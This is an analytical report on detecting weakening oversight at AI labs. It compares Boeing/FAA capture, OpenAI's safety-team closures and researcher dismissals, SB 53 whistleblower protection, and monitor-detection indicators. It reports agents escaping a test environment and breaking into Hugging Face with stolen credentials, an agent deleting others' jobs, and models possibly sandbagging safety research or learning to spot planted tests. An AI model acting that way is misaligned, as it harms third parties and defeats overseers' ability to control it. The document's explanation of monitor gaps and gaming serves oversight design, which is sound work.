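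Fear of retaliation fell much less than interference did. In 2022, more members feared retaliation for reporting interference than said they had encountered interference. Eugene Soltes, the Harvard professor who ran the survey, thought that veteran engineers had "lingering doubt" about whether the culture had changed. He added that about 20% of staff at large multinationals typically report such fear. Mike Dostert, a retired FAA safety engineer, called the result terrible. A level of fear that is ordinary at other companies may still be too high for these engineers, because they were acting on a regulator's behalf.

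Boeing surveyed more than 900 employees in 2025, with a 62% response rate, and reports a statistically significant improvement in perceptions of interference since 2022. Results were less favourable among factory workers, most of whom do not act for the FAA. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024) reports that only 47% of about 2,100 manufacturing staff surveyed in May 2024 agreed that schedule pressure did not lower their team's standards.

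### The congressional inquiry and the expert panel

The House inquiry lasted 18 months and collected about 600,000 pages of records. Its report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, blamed the crashes on poor technical assumptions and a lack of openness at Boeing, and on weak oversight that it attributed to "regulatory capture" of the FAA. It found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Lincoln Daily News' *FAA employees report industry pressure* (2020) quotes an anonymous FAA employee who, in a survey of the agency's staff, summed up the message from above as "Don't rock the boat with Boeing".

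Capture does not explain everything that went wrong. The FAA did not receive a full, clear picture of how MCAS worked until January 2019, after the first crash. A regulator that lacks information can approve a dangerous design without favouring the manufacturer. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules, and the committee concluded that the rules themselves were flawed.

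Congress then ordered the expert panel's review. The panel conducted more than 250 interviews, read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys. By then Boeing had separated the administration of its unit from the engineers who design its aircraft. The panel found that this reduced opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings used to decide who is furloughed first. Some engineers officially had a new supervisor but still reported to the old one.

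Some employees told the panel that they had not received an expected raise after bringing up safety concerns, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. They could have missed the raise for other reasons, so Boeing would need to compare the pay of employees who had brought up concerns with that of similar colleagues who had not.

The panel also heard that FAA managers had sometimes made agreements with Boeing that overruled both unit members and the FAA's oversight team, without consulting either. The panel asked Boeing for measurements of whether its reforms were working but received none, so it could not say how much the reforms had achieved. Some employees mentioned that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews, so the interviews may understate the problems.

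### What changed at Boeing

A 2020 law requires free communication between unit members and the FAA, and the FAA's *N 8100.19* sets out how that communication should work. Every member of Boeing's unit now has a named contact at the FAA. In 2022 Boeing appointed an ombudsperson to advise members in confidence. The FAA fined Boeing $1.2 million in 2021, partly for putting undue pressure on members (AirlineGeeks, *FAA Renews Program Allowing Boeing to Carry Out Agency Tasks*, 2025). The FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation in 2022 for three years instead of the usual five, and for another three in 2025.

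The FAA has been slower to deal with individual complaints. *FAA Oversight of Boeing 737 and 787 Production* (2024), a report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, found that changes to the FAA's review process had delayed decisions on allegations of undue pressure. FAA managers had started a request to expand the unit's powers without knowing that such allegations were being investigated. According to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee, the inspector general recommended setting measurable criteria for Boeing to meet before the FAA returned powers it had taken away.

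One of those powers was issuing airworthiness certificates, the final confirmation that a finished aircraft is safe to fly. The FAA had taken over this task for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks. According to the FAA (2026), it gave the task back to Boeing in July 2026 after both had produced comparable findings about production quality for eight months.

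This comparison is better evidence than a survey because it is based on what the reviewers found. But Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing results, and both sides could have missed the same defects. The comparison also covered only finished aircraft, while the fatal errors in the 737 MAX were in its design. A lab could run a similar test by having outsiders decide a random half of its borderline release cases, without announcing in advance which ones.

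### OpenAI's safety teams from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI replied that it was integrating the work more deeply into the rest of its research.

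That month the news site Vox also reported that OpenAI's exit agreements had threatened departing staff with the loss of their vested shares if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms. At the end of May, the board set up a Safety and Security Committee that included the chief executive, Sam Altman. He left it in September 2024, when it became an independent oversight committee.

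In October 2024, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, left the company, saying he wanted to work and publish more independently. OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team in September 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026. It moved the team's few members to other jobs and described the change as routine reorganisation.

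OpenAI closed three teams in less than two years, which is a reason to look closer but doesn't establish capture. It kept publishing safety research after each closure, including much of the work on written reasoning described earlier. It also later found and disclosed its own mistakes in grading that reasoning. Someone with access could check what happened to each team's unfinished projects and whether its successors had the same right to object to a release.

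### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper whose first two authors were Korbak and Balesni, had warned labs to protect written reasoning as a source of evidence.

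The three published a letter on 8 October, addressed to OpenAI's safety committees, in which they denied mishandling sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Each also gave an account of what had happened:

- Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The letter said that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.
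- Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and had reported it within minutes.

Wang's account comes from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by Koch and two other supporters of AI whistleblowers. They point out that Altman had called employee-like access for outside evaluators a great idea less than three weeks before the dismissals.

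The researchers also feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had made the remaining staff less willing to speak freely and disagree openly about safety.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details, according to the Associated Press report by Chan (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

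The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. The researchers have described their conduct in more detail, but they have an interest in how it looks. OpenAI may have a duty to protect personnel records and company secrets, but that secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking its claim. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a rule that the company enforces only against people who have become inconvenient. The reasons may also differ among the three researchers.

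An independent investigator would need the rules as they stood before the dismissals, the messages in question, and any permission the researchers had to share them. The most useful comparison would be with other employees who had shared similar material or opened the wrong email. If OpenAI had dismissed or disciplined them too, its explanation would be much stronger. The investigator would also need to know whether OpenAI's investigation began before or after the researchers raised objections that managers disliked.

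Even justified dismissals could make colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI can study that effect separately by comparing how often safety staff contacted outside assessors and put objections in writing before and after 1 October. Some decline in contact could be harmless if staff had become more careful with secrets, but that would be a weaker explanation for a decline in written objections inside the company.

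### Possible indicators of pressure

A lab can track several signs of pressure on its safety staff, all of which also have innocent explanations:

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would help decide |
|---|---|---|
| More staff report pressure in an anonymous survey | They have come to trust the survey | Whether the pressure changed any of their findings |
| Managers overrule a larger share of objections | The objections have become weaker | A blind review of the cases and the recorded reasons |
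| A team gets fewer staff or less computing power than promised | The work has moved elsewhere or become cheaper | Which planned safety work nobody did |
| Reviews get shorter | Automated tests have become faster | Whether reviews end because the tests are finished or because the launch date has arrived |
| More safety staff leave | Competitors are paying more | Turnover in similar teams, and exit interviews by an outsider |
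| Few people use the reporting channels | There is little to report | How many people had a concern and kept it to themselves |

Survey answers depend on whether people believe that the survey is anonymous. On a safety team of 12, a breakdown by office and job title could identify almost everyone. One solution is randomised response. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. No single "yes" then reveals anything, but the lab can still estimate the share p of people who have felt pressure from the share y who answered "yes":

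p = 2y − 1

If 65% answer "yes", about 30% have felt pressure. Protecting respondents' privacy makes this estimate less precise. With 200 people, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, twice what it would be for a direct question. With 30 people, it is about 34 points, too wide to be useful. A small team would do better with confidential interviews by someone outside the company.

The share of objections that managers overrule can fall because staff have stopped raising the ones they expect to lose. Suppose safety staff raise 50 objections in a year and managers overrule 20 of them, or 40%. The next year, staff hold back 15 such objections, and managers overrule five of the remaining 35, or 14%. Managers look more receptive, but they accepted 30 objections in both years. The lab should publish the number of objections as well as the share, and have managers write down their reasons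 before anyone knows how the release turned out. The testimony that OpenAI's safety committee twice asked for models to be delayed is hard to interpret without knowing how many models it reviewed and what happened to its other objections.

A promise of a percentage of resources needs to specify the total it is based on. OpenAI's 20% pledge referred to the computing power it had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total computing power later grew tenfold, the same amount would be 2% of the new total, so the company could keep its promise while safety research's share fell. People familiar with the Superalignment team told Fortune in 2024 that it had never received the promised amount. A record of computing hours requested, granted and used would show whether that was true, and whether the team had enough work to use the hours.

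The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to assess new models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. More efficient testing can still leave testers too little time, since an automated test may finish overnight while people need weeks to interpret a surprising result. To track whether reviewers have enough time, a lab could record which planned tests were unfinished at release and how often it granted reviewers' requests for more time.

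Departures are easy to count but vary a lot by chance. In a team of 25 with a normal turnover of 20% a year, five people would leave on average, and eight or more would leave in about one year in nine. Exit agreements can also hide why people left. Until May 2024, staff leaving OpenAI risked losing their shares if they criticised the company, so their silence is little evidence that they were satisfied.

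### Why few complaints can mean health or fear

A count of complaints has the same weakness as a count of a monitor's flags. Ten complaints could mean that staff reported half of 20 problems or a tenth of 100.

Boeing's 2016 survey suggests how large the gap between felt and reported pressure could be. If 39% of 520 people felt undue pressure, that is about 200 people. A manager who received a hypothetical 10 formal reports that year would probably have thought the problem was small, even though 95% of the people affected had not filed one. The survey can count them because it goes to everyone, including people who would never file a report.

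People may also report problems in ways that nobody counts. The expert panel found that Boeing employees distrusted the anonymity of the company's reporting system, Speak Up, and preferred to tell their managers. The panel could not verify that anyone systematically recorded and resolved those concerns. Some managers might also have had to investigate complaints from employees in their own reporting chain whose pay they decided. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes the number of reports rising after reporting became more anonymous and more independent of line management. Such a rise can be a good sign even if it makes the dashboard look worse.

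Reporting a concern does little good if nobody responds. Ed Pierson, a former senior manager at the 737 factory, wrote to every member of Boeing's board in February 2019 about exhausted workers and production defects. No one replied, and the second crash happened less than three weeks later. The House inquiry found no evidence that the production problems he described had contributed to either crash. But the board could not have known that when it ignored him, and his colleagues could reasonably have concluded that writing to the board was pointless.

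When a lab receives few safety reports, it can use an anonymous survey to find out whether staff have few concerns or are afraid to report them. The survey can ask whether people had a safety concern in the past year, whether they reported it and, if not, why. The lab can also compare current staff's answers with those of former employees, who have less to lose. If former employees describe many more unreported concerns, fear is a likely explanation, although people who left unhappy may also remember more problems. The board can test the reporting channel by having someone submit a realistic concern and timing the response, though this wouldn't show whether people dare to use the channel.

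### Whistleblower protection under SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that develop the most capable models. They can report that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They are protected even if they turn out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported.

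The law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. A company may not retaliate against an employee for such a report or use a contract to prevent one. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment without the report.

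Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report and inform officers and directors of reports at least quarterly. These requirements address two of the weaknesses at Boeing, where employees often did not learn what had happened to their reports and the board did not answer Pierson. From 2027, the attorney general will publish yearly aggregate information about the reports that reach the state, though a low number of reports will be as hard to interpret there as it is inside a company.

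An outside evaluator such as METR is not on SB 53's list of recipients, so sharing information with METR would not by itself have been a protected report, whichever account of the OpenAI dismissals is right. Other California law protects employees who report suspected legal violations to the authorities or their superiors, but it would not obviously cover a conversation with a private evaluator. A lab that invites assessors in could fill this gap by promising in writing not to punish staff for answering their questions, and by stating clearly which secrets staff must still keep.

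SB 53 is also better suited to reports of danger than to early reports that oversight is weakening. A researcher whose review time has fallen from four weeks to one may not be able to show a specific and substantial danger. But the law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so breaking a commitment in it can be a violation that employees may report. The researcher can report her one-week review if the framework promises four weeks, but she has much less to report if it promises only "appropriate" time.

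## What the cases share, where they differ, and which indicators follow

In most of these cases, the number that managers watched stayed normal because it did not measure the safeguard that had weakened.

| Case | What weakened | What still looked normal | What revealed it | How late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research tests | Their power to rule out a capability | Staff survey, with 0 of 16 worried | The scores, then METR's review of the survey | Anthropic reported it at release |
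| OpenAI's training graders | Written reasoning as evidence | Training and release | Automated scan of past runs | After release |
| Anthropic's contractor chats | Filters and flags | Zero flags | Discovery that a test setting had turned them off | Eleven months |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations | Monitoring of test runs | No alerts | Transcript review, begun after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure | About three months |
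| Approval of agents' commands | Users' attention | 93% to 97% approval | Planted dangerous commands | Unknown |
| European airport X-rays | Planted images as a measure of skill | Hit rate near 90% | Covert tests, in which screeners caught 79% | Both ran over the same four years |
| Texas City refinery | Control of leaks and fires | Lowest injury rate ever | Explosion | At least two years |
| Davis-Besse reactor | Steel reactor head | Green ratings | Inspection prompted by cracks elsewhere | At least four years |
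| Boeing 737 MAX | Independence of certifying staff | Apparent compliance with the rules | Two crashes | Almost two years after a staff survey |
| US audit inspections | Possibly the inspectors | Deficiency rate down from 26% to 8% | Nothing conclusive yet | Unknown |

In all but one case, the evidence that oversight had weakened came from a planted test, a search of old records, another organisation or an accident. The exception is Anthropic's research tests, where the scores themselves showed that the tests had stopped working. Texas City, Davis-Besse and Boeing already had warnings in their own files.

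The delay depended heavily on whether anyone tested the safeguard directly. One planted request for weapons advice each week would have exposed the missing contractor filters within days. According to The Next Web, about 133 million exchanges went through without the filters. The table probably understates the usual delay, since it can include only failures that somebody found.

### How an AI lab differs from a refinery or an airport

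Investigators can measure the corrosion in a reactor head, and airport staff can open a bag, so those industries can check their indicators against what was actually there. AI labs often can't make that comparison. For example, if a model does poor safety research, its developers may never learn whether it lacked the skill or held back. Labs can plant cases with known answers, but they still have to guess how closely those cases resemble real misbehaviour.

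Acid doesn't adapt to a limit on leaks, so an indicator of corrosion may stay valid for decades. Smugglers can study a checkpoint to get around it. Training can also shape a model around whatever its graders reward, even if nobody intends it, so a lab should expect its own indicators to stop being valid over time.

AI systems also change faster. A team that plants 15 cases a week has 195 results after a quarter, but if a new agent model arrives every eight weeks, it has only 120 for each model. With 120 results, the team can reliably detect a fall in the detection rate from 90% to about 76%, but not to 80%. Labs can, however, run thousands of test cases through an automated monitor overnight, while refineries can't rehearse explosions that way.

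The cases also differ in how independent the checker is. Houston's forensic laboratory has a separate quality division write its mock cases. At an AI lab, the monitor may be a model closely related to the agent it monitors, and the company that runs both also writes the report. A lab that copied Houston's method without this separation would get weaker evidence.

### Indicators tied to a safety claim

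Developers of self-driving cars also have to show that a product stays safe as its software changes. They write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The UL 4600 standard requires them to keep checking that argument with safety performance indicators.

*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an SPI as a measured quantity with a threshold that tests a claim in the safety case. The rate at which a camera misses objects becomes an SPI once engineers have worked out how high it can go before their claim about the car fails. A measure of how smoothly the car takes corners may be useful, but it is an ordinary performance measure unless a safety claim depends on it.

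The same method would work on claims that labs already make. METR (2026) lists four general claims in Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. The first is that models trained under the company's standard practices are relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals of their own. Those practices exclude grading a model's written reasoning, so one indicator could be the share of training episodes in which a grader sees that reasoning, with a threshold of zero. The 8% share in Mythos Preview's training would have exceeded that threshold. Anthropic could then no longer have supported the claim by pointing to its standard practices, though the breach wouldn't have proved that the model was dangerous.

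An indicator that stays within its threshold is weaker evidence than one that breaches it. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger et al., 2024) points out that a claim can be false even when all its indicators are within their thresholds, because each indicator detects only some of the ways the claim could fail.

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, add a third element, the exposure over which the threshold applies. In their example, an aircraft that taxis by itself must not run off the side of the runway more than once in a million taxi operations. Even a million operations would be weak evidence, because if the true rate were three times the limit, there would be a 20% chance of seeing no more than one such accident. Denney and Pai therefore also set indicators for the barriers that prevent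 the accident, such as how often the system fails to switch off faulty vision software.

They are particularly concerned about "practical drift", a gradual loosening of several barriers, much like correlated control drift at an AI lab. For example, airport operators might let aircraft stray further from the centreline in good weather to free the runway sooner. The barrier indicators would show the smaller margin before anything went wrong.

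A dynamic safety case is a safety case that its owners keep updating with such measurements. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes how to use counts from operation to revise earlier probability estimates. In a simple version, a lab whose monitor makes 18 catches in 20 tests and then 12 in the next 20 would lower its estimate of the monitor's catch rate from 90% to 75%. When the monitored model changes, the lab should give the older tests less weight because they measured the monitor against a different agent.

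*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) listed when and how to update a safety case after deployment as an open research question. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) partly answers it by recommending that developers name in advance the events that force a reassessment, such as a model update or a jump in capability, and the conditions under which the case stops holding. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that each piece of evidence needs a timestamp and a link to earlier versions, so that readers can tell which system the evidence describes.

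OpenAI has adopted some of this. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. According to 卜淑情, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the company's guidelines require a second team member to look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report. Any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the training run. If someone finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI must start its plan for pausing the affected runs.

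### How strong a safeguard has to be

A threshold for a safeguard should depend on how dangerous the model is. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) pairs two kinds of measure. A key risk indicator tracks the danger, for instance a model's score on hacking tasks, and a key control indicator tracks how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator passes its threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching one.

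Both thresholds follow from the amount of risk the developer will accept, and fixing any two of the three quantities determines the third. For the monitoring of agents, a simple version is:

required detection = 1 − tolerated misses / expected violations

If a lab will tolerate 15 missed violations a quarter and expects its agents to commit 75, its oversight process has to catch 80%. If a new agent does twice as much work and commits 150, the process has to catch 90%. A monitor can therefore become inadequate even if its catch rate stays the same. The lab would need separate limits for different kinds of violation, because one stolen model matters more than 15 deleted files.

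If a developer can't reach the required level of control, Campos and colleagues want it to halt development until it can. They concede that it is hard to connect a capability score to a probability of harm with current methods. The expected number of violations is just as uncertain, so a lab should leave some margin when it sets the control threshold.

They also separate the manager who owns a risk and decides what to do about it from the chief risk officer, who runs the process and challenges those decisions. Combining the two jobs would let someone with a launch deadline judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

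### Diagnosing human oversight and rehearsing it

*Keeping an Eye on AI* divides human oversight into layers that work at different speeds. At a lab, a reviewer might stop one agent today, a researcher might notice over a month that the monitor is catching less, and an internal auditor might check whether the lab then restricted its agents as its policy required. If nobody has the researcher's job, each reviewer may handle individual cases well while oversight as a whole gets worse.

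The framework also separates the reasons an overseer can fail. They may not receive the necessary information, may not notice it, or may misread it. They may also understand the problem but lack the authority, skill or practical means to stop it. More training won't help a reviewer who spots every violation but has no permission to halt the agent. When the researchers documented oversight of a hiring system with the framework, they found that two designated overseers could each leave responsibility to the other.

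Rehearsals can expose such gaps before an emergency. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* proposes that an organisation regularly pick one real case and reconstruct it from its records within a fixed time, perhaps 72 hours. The reconstruction should show what the AI received and produced, which version and settings were in use, and who reviewed the result. The organisation then makes someone responsible for each gap, and repeats the drill once the gaps are fixed.

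A lab could run this drill on one dismissed flag a month. Anthropic would have failed it in the case of the agent that deleted other people's jobs, because it had no monitoring record of what the agent meant to do.

A drill based on records doesn't test whether staff can stop a model in time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which the most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A lab could rehearse this by planting a serious violation at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and timing the pause. OpenAI's guidelines also require training to pause automatically when nobody responds. A lab with such a mechanism should test it separately by having the on-call staff ignore one alert.

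### Eleven indicators for a lab

RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, recommends that safety indicators have a causal link to the risk, and suggests attaching a concrete action to each one. The indicators below apply both ideas to an AI lab. Several, including coverage, review load and the age of exceptions, come from the operational data that Carlucci and colleagues want labs to collect. All the thresholds are illustrative.

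| Indicator | Formula | Data source | Owner | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test headroom | tasks the model passes 10–90% of the time / all tasks | Evaluation runs | Risk office | Below 20% | Stop using the test to rule out a capability |
| Test recognition | runs where the model appears to recognise a test / all runs | Written reasoning, internal probes | Risk office | 10 points above the previous model | Repeat key tests in more realistic settings |
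| Reasoning exposure | episodes where the grader receives the reasoning / episodes checked | Random checks of grader inputs | Internal audit | Any | Pause that set of training tasks |
| Coverage | monitored agent actions / all agent actions | Computing and tool logs | Security | Below 99% | Stop the unmonitored agents |
| Monitor detection | planted violations flagged / planted violations in monitored traffic | Planted tests | Internal audit | Below 85% | Repair the monitor and test it again |
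| Timely resolution | planted violations correctly resolved within an hour / all planted violations | Planted tests | Internal audit | Below 80% | Restrict agents to low-risk work |
| Reviewer detection | planted problems caught / planted problems put straight into the review queue | Planted tests | Internal audit | Below 80% | Cut the workload and look for the cause |
| Review load | hours that careful checks would take / reviewer hours available | Queue records, timed sample | Risk office | Above 85% | Hold back some of the agents' output |
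| Overdue exceptions | permission or monitoring exceptions past their end date | System settings | Security | Any | Cancel them |
| Unfinished tests | planned safety tests not done at release / planned safety tests | Test plan, release record | Risk office | Any | Delay the release, or get the board's written approval |
| Unreported concerns | staff who kept a safety concern to themselves / staff who had one | Anonymous survey | Board committee | Above 25% | Have an outsider interview staff |

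The owner takes the measurement and can force the action, so the owner should never be the team whose work is being examined. "Risk office" means the chief risk officer's staff. The count of all agent actions must come from computing and tool logs, because a monitor can't count actions it doesn't detect.

Test recognition is only a minimum, and the review queue needs planted harmless cases as well as planted problems.

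### A quarter with a steady flag count

Suppose a lab gave its staff a new agent model at the start of the quarter. The monitors produced almost the same number of flags as before, and reviewers confirmed the same number of real violations. The lab had also planted 200 violations in the agents' traffic and put another 195 straight into the reviewers' queue.

| Measure | Last quarter | This quarter | Trigger reached? |
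|---|---|---|---|
| Flags, excluding planted cases | 6,100 | 6,120 | – |
| Real violations confirmed | 60 | 60 | – |
| Coverage | 99% | 96% | Yes |
| Monitor detection | 92% (182 of 198) | 75% (144 of 192) | Yes |
| Timely resolution | 82% (164 of 200) | 56% (112 of 200) | Yes |
| Reviewer detection | 90% (176 of 195) | 88% (172 of 195) | No |
| Review load | 77% | 90% | Yes |
| Overdue exceptions | 0 | 4 | Yes |
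| Unreported concerns | 20% | 22% | No |

The fall of 26 percentage points in timely resolution (95% confidence interval 17 to 35) is far too large to be chance, but the small fall in reviewer detection could easily be. The lab should therefore conclude that the monitor recognises the new agent's violations less often, and that retraining the reviewers would address the wrong problem.

The reviewers are slower, however. The new agent's sessions are longer, so a careful check takes 14 minutes instead of 12. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reviewer and cases arriving at random, the average wait is:

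wait = time per case × load / (1 − load)

The wait roughly triples by this formula, although the number of cases has hardly changed. In the planted test, reviewers identified about 15 violations correctly but took more than an hour. Coverage fell for a separate reason. Staff had exempted four new tools from monitoring for a trial period, and nobody ended the exemptions.

The lab can also estimate how many real violations occurred, by dividing the confirmed ones by the share that its process catches:

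total = confirmed violations / (coverage × monitor detection × reviewer detection)

This gives about 73 violations last quarter and 95 this quarter. Missed violations would have risen from about 13 to 35, with another seven caught late. The estimate assumes that planted violations resemble real ones, and chance alone could have turned a count of 60 into 45 or 75. The lab can therefore be confident that its oversight catches a smaller share of violations, but not that the new agent misbehaves more.

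The lab should immediately cancel the four exceptions and stop the agents that use those tools until a monitor covers the tools. It should return sensitive work to the old agent, which the monitor was better at watching, and hold some of the new agent's output until the queue shortens. Staff then need to collect examples of the new agent's violations, use them to adjust the monitor, and search the quarter's unflagged sessions for violations it missed.

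Before lifting the restrictions, the lab should run a fresh planted test. If it tolerates 15 misses a quarter and now expects 95 violations, it needs to catch 84%, so returning to last quarter's 82% would no longer be enough.

It should also check before the end of the quarter. After two weeks it would have had about 30 planted results, about 17 of them successes. At the old rate, so few successes would occur about once in 1,000 times.

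### Goodhart's law and the cost of measuring

The measurement trap in AI benchmarks is one case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure loses value once people use it as a target. This can happen to every indicator in the table. A team could raise coverage by leaving a new tool out of the total, raise monitor detection by planting easier violations, or lower the review load by assuming that a careful check takes only eight minutes. The same problem can arise without anyone cheating if planted violations leak into training data and an agent learns to tell them from real opportunities.

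Separate owners make this harder, as do planted cases written by outsiders. It also helps to compare measures that trade off against each other. For example, if the review load falls because reviewers are hurrying, reviewer detection should fall too.

Labs need to take particular care with how they reward leaders for safety. According to 卜淑情, OpenAI makes the senior leader of a training run answerable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and counts this in performance reviews. That gives the leader a reason to strengthen the safeguards, but also to keep alarms from going off. A lab could judge leaders by whether they took the required action after an alarm, and never by how few alarms there were.

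The indicators need checking as well. Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs", which look for signs that a set of safety performance indicators has failed. One sign is an accident that no lower-level indicator preceded. Another is a breach that recurs after the supposed fix, and a third is new breaches arriving before staff have analysed the old ones. For a lab, the most useful version may be:

surprise rate = incidents that no indicator warned of / all incidents

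If three of a lab's four serious incidents in a year came as a surprise, the lab is probably measuring the wrong things, even if its metrics look good. Ratiu and colleagues call their list a starting point and have not yet tested it in practice. Counting surprises also misses any failure the lab never learns about.

Measurement takes time away from other safety work. The Joint Research Centre's *Safety Performance Indicators*, a European Commission guide for industrial companies, warns that irrelevant indicators distract from real hazards and leave managers driven by numbers. It adds that small and medium-sized companies may need very few indicators.

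Monitoring is likely to use the most resources. OpenAI estimates that its new system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. The planted tests use fewer resources. In the invented lab, reviewers received 377 planted cases last quarter and spent about 12 minutes on each, for a total of about 75 hours, or 4% to 5% of their time. Writing 395 realistic cases could take longer than reviewing them, so the lab would want to reuse some.

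A lab that can't track all eleven indicators could begin with coverage and timely resolution, which together reveal most failures between an agent's action and a person's decision. When it later shortens the list, it should ask of each indicator whether a breach would change anything the lab does.

### What to publish and what to give an auditor

Publishing these numbers in full could help an attacker, since a list of monitoring exceptions shows where to avoid detection. Carlucci and colleagues therefore propose two levels of disclosure. The public would get aggregated or redacted indicators in regular safety reports. A designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute or a contractor, would get the full operational data in confidence. They note that current regulation does not generally require either level, and that a static safety framework can't show whether controls are still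 working.

The hypothetical lab could publish that its rate of timely resolution fell from 82% to 56%, that its limit was 80%, and that it restricted its agents as a result. It would tell only the auditor which four tools had gone unmonitored and what kinds of violation the monitor missed.

The summary is the weak point because it can mislead without being false, as Anthropic's summary of its research speed-up did. The auditor therefore needs the right to say publicly whether the summary fairly represents the full data. The auditor should also check that the formulas haven't changed. If the lab changes what counts as a planted violation or an agent action, it should publish that quarter's result under both definitions, so that readers don't mistake a new definition for an improvement.
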